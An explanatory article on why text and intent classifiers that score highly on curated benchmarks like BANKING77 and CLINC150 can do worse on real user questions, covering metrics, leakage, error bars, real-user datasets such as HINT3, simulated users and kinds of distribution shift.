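# Why a text classifier that scores well on a curated benchmark can generalise poorly to real user questions

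## What a benchmark score says about a text classifier

A text classifier is a program that sorts pieces of writing into a fixed set of classes. A spam filter is a text classifier with two classes. Customer-service chatbots often begin with a classifier that assigns each message to an intent, a class representing what the customer wants. The intent determines which answer or form the customer gets.

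Developers usually judge a text classifier by its score on a curated benchmark, a labelled dataset whose examples people wrote, selected, balanced or cleaned for testing. Two common benchmarks for classifying intents are BANKING77 and CLINC150. *Efficient Intent Detection with Dual Sentence Encoders* (2020) introduced BANKING77, which has 13,083 customer-service queries in 77 banking intents. CLINC150 has 150 intents from ten domains. Scores on both are high. *DeepOpen* (Song, Naseem and Yuan, 2026) reported 94.1% correct on BANKING77 (2,899 of 3,080 test questions) and 98.0% on CLINC150 (4,411 of 4,500).

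A company that runs a chatbot needs to know what share of real user questions its classifier labels correctly. Real user questions are the ones people type into a working system for their own purposes, kept as they wrote them. This share can be far below the benchmark score. Whether the score predicts it depends on assumptions that can't be checked from the score itself, and these are easier to understand after seeing how a classifier chooses a class.

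### From a question to a class

A fictional shop's help desk sorts questions into five intents: delivery, return, refund, cancellation, and store (opening hours and addresses). A customer types "where is my parcel".

The program first splits the text into tokens. Here the tokens are the four words, though many current models use pieces of words, called subword tokens. The program then turns the tokens into numbers. The simplest scheme lists every word in the training data and records how often each one occurs in the question, which gives 1 for "where", "is", "my" and "parcel" and 0 for every other word. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Naive Bayes, Text Classification, and Sentiment*, describe this as treating the text as a bag of words, because the scheme ignores word order.

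Then comes the scoring. In logistic regression, the method that Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Logistic Regression and Text Classification*, use to introduce the subject, each class k has its own weight for every word. The model multiplies the counts x by the weights w, adds up the products and adds a constant b:

z_k = w_k · x + b_k

Suppose that for delivery "parcel" has the weight 2.1, "where" 0.8, "my" 0.1 and "is" 0, with a constant of 0. Delivery then scores 3.0. "Where" also counts towards store, since people ask where the shop is, and store scores 1.2. Let return score 1.0, refund 0.5 and cancellation 0.2. A function called softmax turns the five scores into shares that add up to 1:

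p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

Delivery gets 0.69, store 0.11, return 0.09, refund 0.06 and cancellation 0.04. The classifier picks the class with the highest share, so the question goes to delivery. The shop can also set a threshold, say 0.5, and pass a question to a human when no class scores above it. In a classifier with a single yes-or-no class, the result depends only on whether the score is above the threshold.

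An algorithm sets the weights using questions that people have labelled. It starts with every weight at zero and runs the model on one question at a time. After each question, it changes each word's weight in proportion to how far the model's probability was from the correct label, multiplied by how often the word occurred in the question. A word that never occurs in training therefore keeps a weight of zero, and a word that happens to accompany a label gets a weight for it even if the word has nothing to do with what the label means.

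Larger systems replace the word counts with an encoder, a neural network that turns a whole question into a list of numbers. Developers first train the encoder on a large body of text. The last step stays much the same. Song and colleagues' BANKING77 system has about 396 million parameters and ends in 77 scores, one per intent. Their CLINC150 system averages the probabilities from four such networks, giving half the weight to one and a sixth to each of the others.

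### The split and the metrics

Suppose the shop has 5,000 labelled questions. It uses 3,500 as the training set, from which the algorithm learns the weights. Another 500 form the validation set, which the developers use to compare versions of the model and choose settings such as the threshold. The remaining 1,000 are the held-out test set, which comes from the same collection as the training data but isn't used until the end. The share of test questions the model classifies correctly is its in-distribution accuracy.

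If data are scarce, developers often use cross-validation instead. They split the collection into k parts, train k times, each time leaving out a different part and testing on it, and average the k results. Jurafsky and Martin point out that every question is then used for testing at some point, so developers can no longer read through the collection for ideas without seeing test questions.

Say the shop's classifier gets 960 of its 1,000 test questions right. Its accuracy is 96%. Broken down by intent, the invented counts look like this:

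| Intent | Test questions | Times assigned | Correct | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery | 500 | 505 | 492 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Return | 200 | 202 | 194 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Refund | 150 | 150 | 142 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Store | 100 | 98 | 97 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| Cancellation | 50 | 45 | 35 | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.74 |

Precision is the share of the questions assigned to a class that belong to it. The classifier assigned 45 questions to the cancellation class and was right about 35, so its precision for that class is 0.78. Recall is the share of a class's questions that the classifier finds. It found 35 of the 50 cancellation questions, so its recall is 0.70. F1 combines precision P and recall R as 2PR/(P + R), an average that stays close to the lower of the two. Macro-F1 is the plain mean of the F1 values of all classes, which is 0.92 here.

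Macro-F1 is four points below accuracy. The whole difference comes from the cancellation class, which makes up only one in twenty test questions and so barely affects accuracy. Jurafsky and Martin give an extreme example in which 100 of a million tweets are about a company's pies. A program that always answers "not about pie" has 99.99% accuracy and zero recall.

AUC, the last of the usual metrics, needs no threshold. It is the chance that a classifier gives a random positive example a higher score than a random negative one. Suppose two cancellation questions get cancellation scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and three other questions get 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Pairing each cancellation question with each of the others gives six pairs. The cancellation question has the higher score in five of them, so the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. A classifier can have a good AUC and still have a badly placed threshold. With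 a threshold of 0.5, this one would miss one of the two cancellation questions and wrongly flag one of the other three.

### Leakage

All these numbers rest on the assumption that the test questions are new to the classifier. Leakage occurs when information about the test data gets into the training or the choice of model. The simplest example is a duplicate question. If "where is my parcel" appears twice in the shop's collection, a random split may put one copy in the training set and the other in the test set. A model that has merely memorised the first copy will then get the second one right.

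Duplicates can be very common. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026), an audit of a benchmark for sorting page images into sixteen document types, found that 35.2% of the test documents had a duplicate or near-duplicate in the training data. The figure was 82.2% for specifications and 7.0% for emails. The overall rate for validation documents was almost the same, 35.4%, which suggests that the duplicates are spread through the whole collection and that another random split would have a similar overlap. Pooling datasets can add more duplicates. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026), a study of classifiers that detect malicious prompts, found that 10.5% of the prompts across its datasets were exact duplicates, all of them harmless prompts.

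Overlap between training and test data adds more to some scores than to others. In *Memorization vs. Generalization*, Elangovan, He and Verspoor (2021) split a collection of biomedical texts in two ways. The first split was random, so passages from one document could appear in both the training and test sets. The second kept each document in a single set, and the F1 of all three models they tried was more than ten points lower, with the best falling from 77.9 to 64.4. Similarity to the training data mattered less on SST-2, a benchmark of positive and negative sentences about films. When they divided its test set into four equal groups by similarity, accuracy stayed between 92.8% and 94.1%. The gap was wider at the extremes, with 85.0% accuracy on the least similar sentences and 96.8% on the most similar, but those groups held only 1.1% and 3.5% of the test set.

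Information also leaks, even without copied text, when developers use the test score to choose a model. Roth (2026) measured this in *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, using 2,047 datasets of tables rather than texts. Picking the best of ten model configurations by test score raised the AUC by 0.040 on average, compared with picking one at random. Part of that gain is real, since some configurations are better. Picking the best of ten random seeds, the numbers that start the chance elements of training, is closer to pure luck. It added 0.045 on average, but only 0.007 in a comparison at 5,000 rows. Computing the input scaling from all the data, including the test rows, made no measurable difference, although textbooks warn about it prominently. The 94.1% on BANKING77 is the best of three seeds, and Song and colleagues disclosed that they picked it after testing. The mean of the three was 94.0%,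 so the choice hardly matters here.

A newer way for test questions to leak into a classifier is through the large model it is built on. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports an experiment in which four public base models answered benchmark questions and then kept generating text. One of them, ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, reproduced 85% of the test questions in OpenBookQA, a science quiz, including options and answers that were not in its input. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced none. When every leaked example was marked wrong, ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks fell by 16.6 points, moving it from first to last among the four. That correction is harsh, because a model might have solved some of those questions anyway. None of the 20 is an intent benchmark, but an intent classifier built on a public base model carries the same risk, and Song and colleagues write that they have not ruled it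 out for their own scores.

### What 96% guarantees

Suppose the shop has avoided all this and its 1,000 test questions are clean. Then 960 correct answers support a precise claim. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions of a test as a random draw from a much larger, unseen population of questions. Under that assumption, an accuracy p on n questions has the standard error

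SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

and the 95% interval is p ± 1.96 × SE. For the shop, SE is √(0.96 × 0.04/1,000), or 0.0062, and the interval is ±1.2 points, from 94.8% to 97.2%. If the shop repeated the exercise many times with 1,000 new questions from the same population, about 95 in 100 such intervals would contain the classifier's accuracy on the population as a whole. The same formula gives about ±0.8 points for the BANKING77 score and ±0.4 for the CLINC150 score.

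The formula holds only if the questions are drawn independently. If the shop had paid ten people to write 100 questions each, each writer's questions would resemble one another, and the thousand would carry less information than a thousand independently drawn questions. Miller calculated the correction for reading tests with many questions about each passage, and on one test the corrected standard error was three times the uncorrected one. A correction of that size would widen the shop's interval to almost ±4 points. Cross-validation has a similar problem because its k training sets overlap. In the tables that Roth studied, the usual 95% intervals from cross-validation contained the accuracy measured on a large separate sample only 55% of the time.

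The confidence interval describes accuracy on the questions that the makers of the collection would have gathered if they had carried on in the same way. It accounts only for chance in which of those questions were sampled. With a million test questions from the same source, it would shrink to ±0.04 points, but accuracy on customers' questions would be as uncertain as before.

Even within a single dataset, a classifier's score can depend heavily on how the test questions are chosen. Larson and Shah (2026), in *Splytters*, trained one type of classifier on different splits of CLINC150, using the same pool of questions and the same 150 intents each time. With a random split, it reached a balanced accuracy (the mean recall over all classes) of 97.7%. For a harder split, they grouped similar questions, chose for the test set those whose intent was in the minority within their group, and filled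 the rest of the set with the questions closest to these. The score fell by 18.8 points to 78.9%. Real users don't ask only such awkward questions, so this score doesn't predict performance in use either.

Accuracy does not always fall when the test data differ from the training data. Larson and Shah split SST-2 so that the training sentences averaged 7.2 words and the test sentences 15.3. A second classifier could tell the two sets apart almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.995, but sentiment accuracy did not drop.

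### From the benchmark to the users

A score of 96% on the test set means the classifier will get about 96% of new questions right if they come from the same source as the benchmark. To conclude that it will do as well on customers' questions, the shop has to make four more assumptions.

1. Users word their questions as the benchmark does.
2. The classes occur among user questions in the same proportions as in the benchmark, and the labels mean the same.
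3. Every user question fits one of the classes.
4. The cues on which the classifier relies also hold for users.

Therefore, the classifier gets about 96% of user questions right.

The four premises would not need checking if the shop had drawn its test questions at random from the messages the classifier will face and labelled them by its own rules. Curated benchmarks are built differently, and the result is called distribution shift, which means any difference between the probability distribution of the training data and that of the data met in use. Each premise covers one part of that difference, and any one can fail while the others hold.

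Only the first premise fails if customers ask about the same five things in the same proportions but write "wheres my stuff" where the benchmark has "Where is my parcel?"

A benchmark can also match the wording of real questions but not the proportion of each intent. After a botched sale, cancellations might rise from 5% to 30% of the questions, with delivery at 30%, return and refund at 15% each, and store at 10%. Accuracy would then fall to 89%, even if recall for each intent stays as in the table above. A shift towards delivery, the easiest intent, would raise accuracy. People can also interpret the labels differently. The benchmark's labellers may count "I sent it back, where's my money?" as a refund question while the shop's staff count it as a return, so one group would mark as wrong an answer that the other considers correct.

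The third premise fails when a customer asks whether the shop sells gift cards. The question belongs to none of the five intents, but the softmax shares always add up to 1, so one intent always ranks highest. Unless a threshold rejects that intent, the customer gets an answer about something else. Scores on the 150 intents of CLINC150 exclude such questions, and Song and colleagues state that accuracy on questions inside the classes does not establish performance outside them or in deployment.

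The fourth premise is the hardest to check using only the benchmark. Suppose one employee wrote all the cancellation questions in the shop's collection and usually began them with "please". Training would then give "please" a large weight for cancellation. The cancellation questions in the test set would come from the same employee, so the cue would work there too and raise the score. But real customers use "please" in questions of every kind. Even if they used the same words as the benchmark, equally often and in the same mix of intents, the classifier would still send parcel questions containing "please" to the cancellation desk.

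## How benchmark questions differ from the questions users write

The first of the four premises was that users word their questions like those in the benchmark. Whether this holds depends largely on who wrote the benchmark questions and what they knew and wanted at the time.

### Where benchmark questions come from

Many benchmark questions come from crowd workers, people who do small paid tasks online. To collect delivery questions, the shop might give each worker a prompt: "You have ordered something and want to know where it is. What do you ask?" The workers know the intent before they type. They have no real order to refer to, so they have to spell out the whole request. A customer who opens the chat from an order page may type only "still nothing". The prompts also can't cover events that happen after they are written. In *HINT3*, Arora, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2020) criticise CLINC150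 and HWU64, another crowdsourced intent benchmark, for lacking slang, the phrasings of people from different cultures, and context from where the customer found the chatbot.

Other datasets come from experts who imitate users. *Do Large Language Models Need Intent?* (2025) describes two from customer service. Bitext had linguists generate and curate the questions for one and balance them across intents. For the other, NatCS, annotators acted out conversations between customers and agents, following patterns observed in real calls. The second method gives less predictable dialogues, but they can contain only the patterns that somebody noticed. Qi, Pan and colleagues (2020) note in *Benchmarking Commercial Intent Detection Services with Practice-Driven Evaluations* that two older intent benchmarks, ATIS and SNIPS, contain no typing errors because they were meant for voice assistants.

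A company with a working chatbot can take questions from its logs, which preserve them as users wrote them. *Efficient Out-of-Scope Detection in Dialogue Systems via Uncertainty-Driven LLM Routing* (2025) uses 6,492 messages from a live system, labelled by hand with 42 intents. But companies rarely publish such logs. *The Hidden States Cookbook* (2026) reports a project for Axya, a manufacturing procurement company that could not share its customers' conversations for privacy, legal and contractual reasons. The researchers instead used bank customers' questions from BANKING77 and added artificial noise to imitate real typing.

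Some companies have transcripts of real chats between customers and human staff, but people write differently to a person than to a program. Zhang and Yu (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, had a language model rate customers' messages on a scale of 1 to 5. Messages to human agents scored 14.5% higher for politeness and 5.3% higher for grammar than messages to a chatbot. The two groups did not differ significantly in how informative or clear they were.

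Zhang and Yu then trained an intent classifier on 13,000 opening messages to human agents and tested it on 1,357 messages to chatbots. Adding a terse and an elaborate rewrite of each message to the training data raised accuracy by 2.9% relative to training on the originals alone. Part of that gain may come from having about three times as much data. Training on only the terse rewrites lowered accuracy by 2.6%, even though they were supposed to resemble what people type to chatbots. Zhang and Yu published only relative changes, so it is unknown how much accuracy drops when a classifier trained on messages to human agents is tested on messages to chatbots.

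### HINT3: expert-written training questions, real test questions

HINT3 uses imitated questions for training and logged ones for testing. Arora and colleagues, who worked at the chatbot company Haptik, took their data from three clients' live chatbots: SOFMattress, which sells mattresses; Curekart, which sells fitness supplements; and Powerplay11, which runs online fantasy sports games. Experts studied past user queries and then wrote the training questions, trying to sound like users. The test sets consist of the first messages that real users sent over 15 days. Some of these messages belong to one of the intents (in scope), and the rest do not (out of scope).

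| Dataset | Intents | Training questions | In-scope test questions | Out-of-scope test questions | Out-of-scope share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOFMattress | 21 | 328 | 231 | 166 | 42% |
| Curekart | 28 | 600 | 452 | 539 | 54% |
| Powerplay11 | 59 | 471 | 275 | 708 | 72% |

The HINT3 annotators labelled every message in a non-Latin script or a mixture of languages as out of scope, which accounts for some of the out-of-scope share. In-scope accuracy on HINT3 therefore excludes mixed-language questions, even though mixing languages is one of the clearest ways users' questions differ from benchmark questions.

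The questions in the test sets differ in other ways too. "Trail option are there" misspells "trial" as another English word. "Role of electrolytes powder" is a fragment. "Can diabetic patient have it" doesn't specify what "it" is, though the customer presumably had it on the screen. "How will u deliver with this LockDown in place ?" is about an event that none of the intents covered.

Arora and colleagues tested four chatbot platforms (Google's Dialogflow, Microsoft's LUIS, the open-source Rasa and their own company's Haptik) and a classifier built on Google's BERT encoder. They set the threshold at 0.1, low enough to show roughly the best in-scope accuracy each system could reach. Each cell below gives in-scope accuracy in per cent, first with the full training set and then after they removed paraphrases from it.

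| Dataset | Dialogflow | Rasa | LUIS | Haptik | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOFMattress | 73.1 → 65.3 | 69.2 → 56.2 | 59.3 → 49.3 | 72.2 → 64.0 | 73.5 → 57.1 |
| Curekart | 75.0 → 71.2 | 84.0 → 80.5 | 72.5 → 71.6 | 80.3 → 79.8 | 83.6 → 82.3 |
| Powerplay11 | 59.6 → 55.6 | 49.0 → 38.5 | 48.0 → 44.0 | 66.5 → 59.2 | 58.5 → 53.0 |

With full training data, accuracy ranged from 48.0% to 84.0%, whereas systems of this kind had scored above 90% on benchmarks such as CLINC150. The test sets are small. The standard error formula gives an interval of ±5.7 points around BERT's 73.5% on SOFMattress, so the ranking of the best three systems there means little, but the 16.5-point gap between BERT's score and 90% is much larger than that margin.

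The questions that the platforms misclassified often share a word with the wrong intent's training questions. All four platforms assigned "20 % discount available on emi" to the intent for monthly instalments (EMI), although the customer was asking about a discount. "Ergo 7272 inches price?" was assigned to the intent for the Ergo mattress's features instead of the one for prices. Three of the four assigned the "trail option" message to the intent for paying cash on delivery, whose training questions included "Can I get COD option?"

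People also found the messages hard to label. Annotators agreed on 75.8% of the SOFMattress messages, 80.0% for Curekart and 73.4% for Powerplay11, and experts settled the conflicts. According to Arora and colleagues, a major reason was that the intents had no clear criteria and sometimes overlapped. *Efficient Out-of-Scope Detection* reports that no annotation guidelines are available for HINT3 and describes using a language model to write some from the training questions. The disagreement means that some of the classifiers' "errors" are answers another careful reader would have accepted, though the agreement rates are not an upper limit on accuracy, since Rasa got 84.0% on Curekart.

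Arora and colleagues removed paraphrases from the training questions using an entailment model, which estimates whether one sentence follows from another. They went through each intent's questions in order and dropped any that had an entailment score above 0.6 in both directions with an earlier one. This left 180 questions for SOFMattress, 413 for Curekart and 261 for Powerplay11. They argue that a system that understood the questions should lose almost no accuracy, because the remaining questions still cover every meaning. The relative loss in accuracy ranged from 0.6% for Haptik on Curekart to 22.3% for BERT on SOFMattress, where accuracy fell by 16.4 percentage points.

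The experiment shows that the systems depended on having several wordings of the same request, but it doesn't establish Arora and colleagues' conclusion that they had merely learned spurious patterns. Removing paraphrases also shrank the training set, by 45% for SOFMattress and Powerplay11 and by 31% for Curekart, and Arora and colleagues didn't compare this with removing the same number of questions at random. Curekart, which lost the smallest share of its questions and kept the most per intent, had the smallest drop in accuracy.

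### How much of the gap is due to wording

Accuracy is 48–84% on HINT3 and over 90% elsewhere. The difference seems to come from real users' wording, but measuring that effect would require a second test set for each chatbot, written by the same experts who wrote the training questions. HINT3 has no such test sets, so its in-distribution accuracy is unknown and the transfer gap cannot be computed.

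Small training sets could explain much of the difference. HINT3 has between 8 and 21 training questions per intent on average, against about 130 in BANKING77. Qi and colleagues, who worked at IBM, trained BERT on BANKING77 with 5 questions per intent, with 30 and with all of them. Placed beside the HINT3 results, their figures look like this:

| Dataset | Intents | Training questions per intent | BERT's in-scope accuracy |
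|---|---|---|---|
| BANKING77 | 77 | 5 | 68.3% |
| Powerplay11 | 59 | 8 (average) | 58.5% |
| SOFMattress | 21 | 16 (average) | 73.5% |
| Curekart | 28 | 21 (average) | 83.6% |
| BANKING77 | 77 | 30 | 88.9% |
| BANKING77 | 77 | about 130 (average) | 93.3% |

Except on Powerplay11, accuracy on the real-user datasets is about what their amount of training data would predict. This comparison is rough because the HINT3 datasets have fewer intents, which should make them easier, but their training questions are spread unevenly over those intents, which makes them harder. The comparison also depends on the choice of benchmark. BERT reached 83.8% on CLINC150 with just five questions per intent, and all three HINT3 results are poor by that standard.

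Another way to separate the two causes is to use no training questions. In *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification*, Ganesh, Dozier and Seals (2026) gave 41 freely available large language models (LLMs, the kind of program behind ChatGPT) a question and a list of intents, and asked for the matching intent. The highest accuracy on each dataset was 70.8% for BANKING77 and, among the HINT3 datasets, 76.0% for Curekart, 73.1% for SOFMattress and 53.7% for Powerplay11. The average across all the models was 38.8% for BANKING77, 36.4% for Curekart, 37.8% for SOFMattress and 29.9% for Powerplay11.

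Without the advantage of a large training set, BANKING77 is about as hard as two of the three real-user datasets. Those two have far fewer intents to choose from, but the wording of real questions may offset that advantage. The test sets differ slightly from the original ones. Ganesh and colleagues count 253 questions for SOFMattress, 459 for Curekart and 309 for Powerplay11, while Arora and colleagues had 231, 452 and 275 in scope.

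Powerplay11 is the hardest dataset in all of these comparisons, probably in part because of how its intents are defined. It had the lowest annotator agreement, and Ganesh and colleagues cite earlier work in which clearer intent names raised accuracy on it by up to 5.23 points. It also gained the least from stronger models. Arora, Jain and Merugu compared seven LLMs with a small encoder tuned on the training questions (*Intent Detection in the Age of LLMs*, 2024). The best LLM raised F1 from 0.672 to 0.815 on SOFMattress and from 0.709 to 0.779 on Curekart, but only from 0.639 to 0.668 on Powerplay11. If odd wording were the main obstacle in Powerplay11, models trained on a vast amount of informal text should have improved more on it.

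Unfamiliar wording lowers accuracy even when everything else stays the same. For each intent, Qi and colleagues picked the five test questions whose vocabulary was least like that of the training questions. BERT's accuracy fell from 93.3% on the full test set to 81.7% on this subset for BANKING77, and from 96.8% to 87.6% for CLINC150. These are the most unusually worded questions in each benchmark, so the drop is larger than one would expect for an average user.

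Ganesh and colleagues artificially altered the text of MASSIVE, a benchmark of voice-assistant commands. Among the 28 models that did reasonably well on the original commands, random typing errors lowered accuracy by between 1.3 and about 26 points, and swapping neighbouring words lowered it by 2.2 points on average. Removing punctuation made almost no difference. Putting everything in lower case made none for any model, which suggests that the commands had no capital letters to begin with. Models that scored higher on the original commands weren't always more robust. Qwen2-7B-Instruct had the highest accuracy on them, 71.8%, but lost 11.7 points to typing errors, while Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct started at 62.4% and lost 1.3. The study tried each change with only one random seed, so the exact figures for single models are uncertain.

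Benchmark questions can also differ from users' questions in average length. The HINT3 questions in the same study average 6.6 to 7.0 words, compared with 8.3 in CLINC150 and 11.9 in BANKING77. But the commands in MASSIVE average 6.8 words, so a benchmark can match the average length of users' questions without containing any of them.

### A benchmark made of real questions

A benchmark built from real questions can still differ from what users write, because the people who build it select and edit the questions. In *Text Understanding from Scratch*, Zhang and LeCun (2015) built a widely used topic benchmark from an October 2007 copy of Yahoo! Answers, a website where people posted questions they wanted answered, sorted into categories such as health or sports.

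Zhang and LeCun kept only the ten largest categories. By their counts, these hold 2.75 million of the site's 4.48 million questions, so about 39% of the questions belong to none of the benchmark's classes. They drew the same number of questions from each category, 140,000 for training and 6,000 for testing, although the site had 3.5 times as many questions about family and relationships as about sports.

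The third change is that Zhang and LeCun joined each question to the answer chosen as best, so the classifier reads both. The question "how do I get rid of this?" could be about a rash or a computer virus, but an answer that mentions antivirus software makes the topic clear. A system that has to route a question when it arrives has no answer to read. The score therefore measures how well a classifier sorts questions that already have answers, and is weak evidence of how well it would route new ones.

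Even with the answers, accuracy ranged from only 56% to 71%, depending on the method. The best classifier got 75.6% on its own training data and 71.1% on the test set, so most of its errors were not due to unfamiliar questions. Zhang and LeCun suspect that some categories are hard to tell apart, and their classifier often confused "Society & Culture", "Education & Reference" and "Business & Finance". Low accuracy on real questions can come from the classes as much as from the wording, as on Powerplay11.

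### Users are not one population

A test set of logged questions represents the people who used that system at that time. Arora, Jain and Merugu had two sets of real shopping questions with the same intents, one from a shopping assistant and one from a question-and-answer forum. They trained only on the assistant's questions. The tuned encoder's F1 fell from 0.617 on the assistant's test questions to 0.462 on the forum's, and the F1 of Claude 3 Haiku, one of the LLMs, fell from 0.715 to 0.619. Some of the difference may be because the forum questions are harder, but they did not train a classifier on forum questions for comparison.

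A much larger study measured how far users' messages differ over time, between groups and between places. Seegmiller and Preum (2026), in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, call their method LENS. They used WildChat, a collection of conversations from April 2023 to May 2024 whose users got free access to OpenAI's models in return for letting researchers keep the data. From it they took 479,000 different opening prompts that a program had classified as English, and split them in three ways:

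- **Time:** twelve periods with equal numbers of prompts. They compared each period with training data that stopped at some earlier period.
- **User group:** eight groups, according to how early people first appeared in the data and how many prompts they sent per day. IP addresses stood in for users.
- **Place:** nine cities and regions, including California, Paris, Moscow and Tokyo.

One measure of the difference between the earlier and later prompts is MAUVE, which researchers had devised to compare machine-written with human-written text. A language model encodes each prompt as a list of numbers, with similar prompts getting similar lists. MAUVE then groups the prompts into clusters and computes the share of each collection that falls into each cluster. For example, if programming questions make up 10% of the earlier prompts and 30% of the later ones, the shares for those clusters will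 differ.

Call the two sets of shares P and Q. For every λ between 0 and 1, MAUVE mixes them:

R_λ = λP + (1 − λ)Q

It then measures how far each one lies from the mixture, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

KL(P‖R) = Σ_i P_i log(P_i / R_i)

For each value of λ, the two divergences give a point with coordinates exp(−c·KL(Q‖R_λ)) and exp(−c·KL(P‖R_λ)), where c is a fixed constant. The MAUVE score is the area under the curve these points form as λ varies. If P and Q are identical, both coordinates are always 1, and so is the score. If the two collections share no clusters, the score is close to 0.

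Random samples of 1,000 prompts from all of WildChat had an average score of 0.96 when compared with each other. The average was 0.61 between user groups, 0.54 between training data and later prompts, and only about 0.05 between places. The score fell further as the delay between the training data and the later prompts grew.

Seegmiller and Preum read 30 pairs of prompts for each kind of split. Later prompts tended to be longer and to give explicit instructions about format, while earlier ones were more casual. People who sent many prompts often reused a template, changing only a few words.

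The figure for places may partly reflect differences between languages. One of the printed Paris prompts is in French, so the language filter let some French through. A few heavy users with templates could also dominate a region's sample. MAUVE doesn't distinguish a change of wording from a change of topic, so a low score shows that two groups of users send different messages, but not whether the first or second premise has failed.

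For each comparison, Seegmiller and Preum trained two answer-writing models, one on prompts from the same source as the test and one on prompts from a different time, user group or place. Another LLM, GPT-4o, then read both models' answers to 100 test prompts and chose the better answer to each. The model with the mismatched training data lost 44% of these contests when the mismatch was in time, 87% when it was in user group and 88% when it was in place. The paper's headline "average loss" of 73% is the average of these three rates, not a fall in accuracy.

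The loss rates don't follow the MAUVE scores either. User groups differed less than time periods by MAUVE, but their loss rate was twice as high. The study is useful for intent classification as evidence that messages vary this much within one service, but it doesn't estimate how many of them a classifier would get wrong.

### Questions from simulated users

Developers without logs can also ask an LLM to write test questions or play the customer. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 compared LLM-written questions with human ones, and most found that the LLM's were longer. In *Towards Understanding Bias in Synthetic Data for Evaluation* (2025), 31 generated search queries tended to be longer than 51 human ones. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) found that simulated customers are too polite and cooperative, and volunteer all the relevant information at the start.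 AI agents completed 63.6% of their tasks with human customers and up to 77.8% with simulated ones.

*Beyond Benchmark Scores* (Kucia and Gawlik, 2026) compares 1,851 LLM-generated questions with 322 questions from students, for a chatbot at a university in Warsaw. The generated questions averaged 15.7 words and the students' questions averaged 6.8. The LLM wrote full sentences, such as one asking which administrative requirements students must fulfil before registering for the coming semester, while the students wrote questions such as "Timetable?" and "Session end date?".

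The topics also differed. Class schedules made up 27.0% of the students' questions and 8.3% of the generated ones. The academic calendar was the subject of 7.5% of the students' questions and none of the generated ones. Nearly half of the students' questions (49%) had no single page in the collection that could answer them, because they needed live or personal information or were too vague. Every generated question had such a page, because the LLM wrote it from one.

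The chatbot's search engine put the right page among its first five results for 82% to 90% of the generated questions, depending on the configuration, but for only 53% to 55% of the student questions that had a right page. Always returning the five most requested pages would have done just as well on the student questions. These results are for search rather than classification, and the student questions came from a survey, not from logs. People may write less when a survey asks what they recently needed to know than when they ask a chatbot, so the survey could explain part of the difference in length.

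In the live system that *The Coverage Illusion* (2026) describes, logged user queries were also shorter than generated ones, averaging 7 words rather than 10 to 20, but they were easier to search for. They were often keyword phrases that a simple search could match directly to the right article. Adding an LLM to the search raised coverage by 32.9 points on one set of generated queries, but by only 14.2 points on real ones. A developer who relied on the generated queries would have concluded that more than 90% of queries needed the LLM, when 27.8% of the real ones did. Generated questions can therefore make a system look better than it is, as in Warsaw, or make a simple system look worse than it is.

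Better generation methods can narrow the difference. In *Can Retrievers Find the Same Paper from Different Aspects?* (2026), annotators compared pairs of queries for scientific papers and judged which looked more realistic. Queries from a purpose-built generation procedure tied with human-written ones in 78% of comparisons, and the rest were split almost evenly. Queries an LLM wrote without that procedure lost to both. Looking realistic is a weaker test than matching what users send, because each query can look natural even if the collection differs from users' queries in topic, length and number of errors.

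A stricter test is to train a classifier to tell simulated messages from human ones. *AutoSim* (Zerhoudi, Mitrovic and Granitzer, 2026) did this with TREC iKAT, a research collection of search conversations. By default, its simulated users wrote 37.5 words per message, compared with 12.8 for people. Telling the LLM to be brief corrected the length of the messages but not what they asked for. The researchers also tried showing it examples of human messages and revising the instructions automatically, but with every prompt the classifier could still tell simulated messages from human ones with an AUC of at least 0.85.

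Zerhoudi and colleagues succeeded by fine-tuning a small LLM, which means training it further so that its weights change. They trained it on messages from the collection, then had it write several versions of each message and trained it again on those that the classifier rated most human. After four rounds the AUC was 0.45, about what guessing would give. Fine-tuning also made the test scores more accurate. On questions for which people's own queries found little, a simulator that relied on a prompt overestimated search quality by 0.136 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the fine-tuned one by 0.014, which is within the margin of error. But fine-tuning needs messages from people, so it can't replace logs for a developer who has none.

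## The kinds of distribution shift and what each does to accuracy

Researchers classify the ways users' questions can differ from a benchmark's by which part of the joint probability P(x, y) has changed. P(x, y) is the probability that the next question is x and its correct label is y.

### Two ways to split the joint probability

The joint probability has two factorisations:

P(x, y) = P(x) · P(y|x) = P(y) · P(x|y)

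In P(x)P(y|x), the first factor is how often question x comes up, and the second is the chance that it has label y. In P(y)P(x|y), the first factor is the share of questions with label y, and the second is the chance that someone with that intent words their question as x.

Covariate shift means that P(x) changes while P(y|x) stays the same. (Statisticians call a model's inputs "covariates".) For instance, the shop's customers might start writing more fragments, while the staff would label each question as they did before.

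Label shift means that P(y) changes while P(x|y) stays the same. For example, after a botched sale, more customers want to cancel, but those who do word their requests the same way cancelling customers did before.

In concept shift, P(y|x) changes, so the same question gets a different label. This happens if the shop starts counting "I sent it back, where's my money?" as a return instead of a refund.

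The names vary from paper to paper. In *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification* (2012), Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues found conflicting definitions of covariate shift, including one under which P(y|x) changes. They call label shift "prior probability shift", and their definition of concept shift requires P(x) to stay the same. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (2022) uses "label shift" for what most others call concept shift.

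A single event can also fit two definitions. If every wording has exactly one correct intent, the botched sale causes both label shift and covariate shift. P(y|x) is then always 0 or 1 and the sale doesn't alter it, but P(x) changes because more cancellation questions arrive. The textbook chapter *Environment and Distribution Shift* describes this overlap and adds that methods built for label shift are often the better choice in such cases, since a list of class shares is much simpler to handle than a distribution over texts.

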